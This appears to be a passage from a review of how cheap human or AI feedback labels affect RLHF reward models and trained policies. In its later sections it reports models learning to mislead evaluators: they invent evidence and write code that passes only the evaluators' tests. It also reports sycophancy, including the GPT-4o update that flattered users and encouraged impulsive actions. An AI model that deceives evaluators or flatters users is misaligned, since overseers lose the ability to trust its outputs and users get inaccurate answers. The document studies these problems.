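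AI judges are known to prefer long answers, but that can't explain the synthetic data's lead, because models trained on it wrote shorter answers. For summaries, the scoring instructions penalized padding and any summary longer than the post. This probably widened that lead, since models trained on synthetic data averaged 92 tokens (words or parts of words) per summary, while those trained on human data averaged 213.

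The price of synthetic data also doesn't reflect the full cost of training the model that wrote the answers. That model had already learned to follow instructions, and the trained models began by imitating it, so they benefited from earlier training that somebody else had paid for. A developer whose model is already the best available has no better model to imitate, and an experiment with 8-billion-parameter models doesn't settle how such a developer should spend its money.

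The conclusions held at any human price from $1.00 to $1.60 a pair, but they could change outside this range. At $0.10 a pair, the lowest cost in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, and at that budget human data would beat AI data on helpfulness for two of the three models. At $7 a pair, the price of an expert comparison, they would cost $70,000.

### Using a few human labels to guide many AI labels

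*Skywork-Reward-V2* used people to guide AI judges. It gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, nearly all with prompts or answers written by models, and kept 26 million after checking. Human annotators produced "gold" labels and AI judges produced "silver" ones. The annotators used search engines and language models to verify facts and code, but made the final decision themselves.

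The first stage ran for eight rounds. In each round the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. It then looked for unchecked pairs resembling those the reward model had found difficult. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice on a gold pair, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up

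A wrong prediction added eight new pairs, a correct one with low confidence (p = 0.6) added four, and a correct one with high confidence (p = 0.9) added one. Several AI judges labelled the new pairs. Each judge's instructions included up to eight similar gold pairs as examples, so one human label could influence many AI labels.

The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept pairs whose existing label agreed with its best reward model and sent many of the others to the AI judges. A second reward model, trained only on gold labels, provided another check. The team also found that it could train on many rejected pairs after reversing their labels.

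In a test of the first round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with showing them none. These results fit the failure of the 12 million uncurated pairs described earlier.

In a separate comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who followed the full procedure with search engines and AI tools improved it by 3.2. Much of the value of the human labels therefore came from verification, which is the slow part of the procedure.

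These results seem to conflict with those of Banerjee and colleagues, who found that AI labels alone worked very well. The difference is probably due to where each team started. Banerjee's models had almost everything to learn about being an assistant, and AI labels taught them the basics cheaply. The Skywork team was improving a reward model that was already good, using data that AI had mostly labelled, so more AI labels added little.

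*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that annotators labelled about 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for roughly nine months, or between 78,000 and 117,000 in total. The team also writes that "fewer than 500K pairs" went through full human verification, but 500,000 pairs would have taken more than three years at that pace, so this figure is best read as a loose upper limit. About 100,000 human labels therefore guided the selection of 26 million pairs, or one label for every 260 pairs. At the project's cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each, the labels would have cost between about $8,000 and $82,000, not counting the unpaid labelling that some of the researchers did.

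Another approach is to decide for each pair whether a person or an AI should label it. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes such a method from the research institute Ai2. The researchers collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs and trained reward models on different mixes of the two. They then fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's score from the kinds of pairs that used human labels. With this formula, they could then simulate many ways of dividing up the pairs and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

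The best mix of human and AI labels, with about 37% human labels, beat the fully human version of the dataset, and other datasets showed a similar pattern. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple cases don't need a person, and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI.

At $0.67 per human label and $0.06 per AI label, this division would cut the cost of 10,000 pairs from $6,700 to about $2,900. The saving applies only to later datasets, because fitting the formula required buying both kinds of label for the first one. The evaluation also used only one benchmark, RewardBench, and the Skywork team found that raising a reward model's score on it from about 80 to over 90 often brought no improvement on newer tests.

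### What is left for people to do

People still have to tell the judge what to look for. In Constitutional AI, an early form of RLAIF from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, then learns from an AI judge's choices between pairs of answers. A few pages of instructions can affect every label, so careful writing is worth paying for. When Lee and colleagues gave their judge more detailed instructions and had it reason first, its agreement with annotators rose only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but people preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time in a comparison of just two policies.

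People also have to check the AI judge. About 800 human labels are enough to estimate an agreement rate near 75% to within three points, which costs around $540 at $0.67 each or $5,600 at $7. But a single average can mislead, because accuracy can vary by task. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with human judgments. The AI labels were right on 78% of open questions but only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the last no better than chance. The judge tended to reward detail and an attractive style over correctness.

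Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on these labels in more comparisons, but the share of its answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. A developer who measured only win rates would have missed this drop. The policy's style had improved, but some of its answers had become less accurate.

Biases that the judge shares with the policy are the hardest to find. If both have learned the same falsehood, the judge will approve it every time. This risk is greatest when both are the same model, as in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments. That policy improved overall, but its overall win rate can't rule out that some errors got worse. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify a judge's biases, and they recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. Experts are expensive, but a developer can have them label a small sample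 of contested or high-stakes answers and leave the rest to the judge.

Labels are largely unnecessary for tasks where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. Li and colleagues compared each final answer with a known solution, automatically ranked correct answers above wrong ones, and used the AI judge only to rank the reasoning of the correct ones. This raised label accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions, while the cost of labelling a prompt with nine answers rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Together with extra training on harmful prompts, it turned the fall in satisfactory answers into a rise of 2.1 points. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses the result of the check directly as the score, so it needs no preference pairs or reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained partly in this way. Liu and colleagues point out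 that the main difficulty is then finding any correct answers to reward, rather than interpreting noisy labels, since the policy may rarely produce one on hard problems. Somebody must also supply the problems and the solutions or tests. A program can confirm that code runs, but people or an AI judge still have to decide whether an explanation is clear or its tone is right.

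## What cheap feedback does to the trained model

When no program can check the answers, a reward model fitted to cheap labels will overrate some of them. Training then pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, including the overrated ones, so a flaw that barely affects the reward model's accuracy can greatly change the policy's behaviour.

### Too few labels, or noisy ones

Over-optimisation means training so hard against an imperfect reward model that its score rises while real quality falls. Measuring this with people would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They treated its scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised answers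 against the smaller models, and tracked the answers' gold scores.

They optimised the answers by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Either way, the gold score could rise and then fall while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the starting model's. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero.

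To study data size, Gao and colleagues kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but they found no clear pattern in how α and β changed. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

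A threshold like this may explain why small budgets of human data helped so little in the equal-money experiment described earlier. But the 2,000 figure is only a rough guide, because the reward models behind it were small by current standards and their labels contained no noise.

Aouad and colleagues later proposed that the KL divergence a developer allows during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n, the divergence is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as many labels justify choosing from between three and ten times as many answers, a range that reflects the gap between their upper and lower bounds. Their formula for peak quality held up even when about a third of the labels contradicted the gold model, but they tested it only by selecting or reweighting existing answers, without training a policy.

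The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on their training settings. To stop at the right moment, a developer needs to know the true quality of the policy's answers, which the reward model's score doesn't show. The developer can find out by asking people to compare the policy's answers with the starting model's at several points in training. Each check needs about 800 labels, as many as checking an AI judge.

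Collecting fresh labels during training should also help. If the developer splits training into k rounds and fits a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. With a fixed budget, more rounds mean fewer labels in each, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

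Noise causes similar damage and is harder to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* trained reward models on data with some labels randomly swapped, then used them to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on clean labels judged the choices. Selection helped less as more labels were swapped, and with half of them swapped it was no better than picking at random. The scores that model gave its choices still rose as it had more answers to choose from. It relied partly on length, and its scores correlated with answer length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels.

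*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a seemingly much milder effect, with accuracy on RewardBench falling from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the labels were random. The two results are compatible because replacing half the labels with random ones leaves the other half intact, while swapping half of all two-way choices leaves no information.

Real labeling errors are also unevenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *Aligning to Illusions* found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps flipped 40% of the reward model's preferences, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. This test is harsher than reality, since annotators who guess on hard pairs still get about half of them right.

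Statistical tests can detect such corruption, but they require either several trained reward models or one known to be clean. Few developers have either, and large errors can go unnoticed for months. *Aligning to Illusions* cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that was found only when someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

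### Too little time, or too little to go on

A hurried judge may approve an answer because it looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers look more convincing. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were right.

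The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters and recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python as evaluators. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

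| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the reading task, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and failed the evaluator's first test.

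The time limit explains little of this increase, because it applied only to the final evaluation and was the same before and after training. It may have raised the overall error rate, and more time might have helped evaluators catch the more persuasive errors, but Wen and colleagues never varied the limit, so the experiment can't show how much. The judgments behind the task-specific reward model came from people who had no time limit. In programming, the reward came from an automatic rule that gave credit to any program that passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had typically relied on two or three simple tests.

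Another experiment also suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, correctness improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less, even though evaluators had the same time limits.

Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading passages had been cut so short that the answer couldn't be determined from them in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. Because of both problems, training could reward little except persuasiveness.

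Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which is newer and can read longer texts, gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward model's score rose. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains the failure to learn, but the earlier fall in accuracy also depended on the model or other details of the setup.

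They repeated one of the three settings, without human evaluators. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut short, but they didn't rerun that task. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. For a buyer of labels, the evidence judges see probably matters more than the time they get. Withholding the source text makes judging faster and cheaper, but the judge can then assess only the argument's style.

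Asking annotators for written reasons is a weak check on hurried work, because people can explain choices they didn't make. In another experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and called it their choice. They noticed 9% of these swaps, and their explanations for the unnoticed ones were as long as those for real choices. The experiment tested whether people remembered their choices, so it doesn't show that the original choices were careless.

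It is more useful to ask annotators to mark the specific passages they like or dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a language model rewrote each disliked passage, and every rewrite produced another preference pair. A comparison took 455 seconds instead of 419, or 9% longer, and yielded about ten pairs instead of one. The extra pairs all concern the same two answers, so a model learns less from them than it would from ten separate comparisons. Still, most of the cost is the careful reading, which the developer pays for either way.

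### Free feedback from users

The best-documented failure involving free feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the usual term for pleasing or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

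The update had supplemented the existing rewards with one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs data was therefore probably one of several causes, and OpenAI did not say it had used the data to save money.

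Before release, automated tests showed no problem, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The user trial had relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so it was unlikely to expose a bias in that feedback. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and may block a release over behaviour problems even when trial results look good.

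Training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. Take a prompt containing a false belief, and suppose the reward model scores every agreeing answer higher than every correcting one by the same gap g. Their result then reduces to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(λg)

where λ is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and that 62% of users prefer agreement. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, g is then 0.5. With λ at 1, the trained policy agrees 29% of the time. With λ at 4, it agrees 65% of the time, slightly more often than users themselves prefer. More labels from the same users would only measure the 62% more precisely.

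Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To apply it, a developer must be able to recognise when an answer endorses a user's belief and when that belief is false. The problem also extends beyond free data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found persistent problems with sycophancy, length and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

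Other researchers have tried to separate careful users from careless ones. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, but it can't easily test the user with questions whose answers it knows. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones choose more or less at random. If careful users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

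1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

When μ is 0.98, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 49 of 50 comparisons, and a user with attentiveness η of 0.2 picks it in about 30. When μ is 0.74, the expected counts are 37 and 27, so the two users are much harder to tell apart. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then estimates each user's level, and the developer keeps labels only from the more attentive users. Estimating μ adds little to the cost because experts can do it from a few tens of examples.

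Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, and trained a model on the results with DPO. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points in all four main tests. When both answers came from the same model, filtering gave no gain, as the theory predicts. Discarding too many users made the results worse because too little data remained.

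These tests used a reward model's choices to simulate attentive users and random choices to simulate inattentive ones. The method therefore addresses noise but not a shared taste for flattery. If the stronger model also flatters more, a user who always rewards flattery will look highly attentive, so the filter will keep their labels.

People who want to harm the model can also submit free feedback, a risk known as data poisoning. Cai and Li's method is designed for bad labels that come from carelessness, so it isn't guaranteed to work against deliberate attacks. A developer who trains on user feedback needs separate defences against these attacks.

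### Only short conversations

Casper and colleagues predicted that alignment would weaken as conversations grow longer, because long conversations take more effort to judge. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which sycophancy persisted over multiple turns. This is consistent with the prediction, but it doesn't show that sycophancy gets worse in longer conversations or that the effort of judging them is the cause.

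One measurement from 2026 suggests that conversation length may not be the main problem. *Aligning to Illusions* tested 13 language models by asking them to choose between two answers, then pressing them in the next turn to change their choice. The median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Two-turn conversations are cheap to label, so the high cost of labelling long ones is unlikely to explain this weakness.

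OpenAI came closer to blaming feedback in its statements about GPT-4o. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This fits the prediction in one respect, since a thumbs-up on a single reply can't record a problem that develops over weeks. But OpenAI blamed the kind of feedback it had used and did not discuss what better feedback would have cost.

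None of these findings shows that cheap labels cause weak performance in long conversations. A shared preference for agreement could produce the same pattern. Under the formula above, the share of agreeing answers changes most when the starting model is about equally likely to agree or disagree, and a user who repeats a false belief over many turns may bring the model closer to that point. A direct test would spend the same sum on two sets of labels, one from short conversations only and one that includes long ones, and compare the resulting policies at different conversation lengths. Repeating the test with larger budgets would show whether spending more closes the gap.
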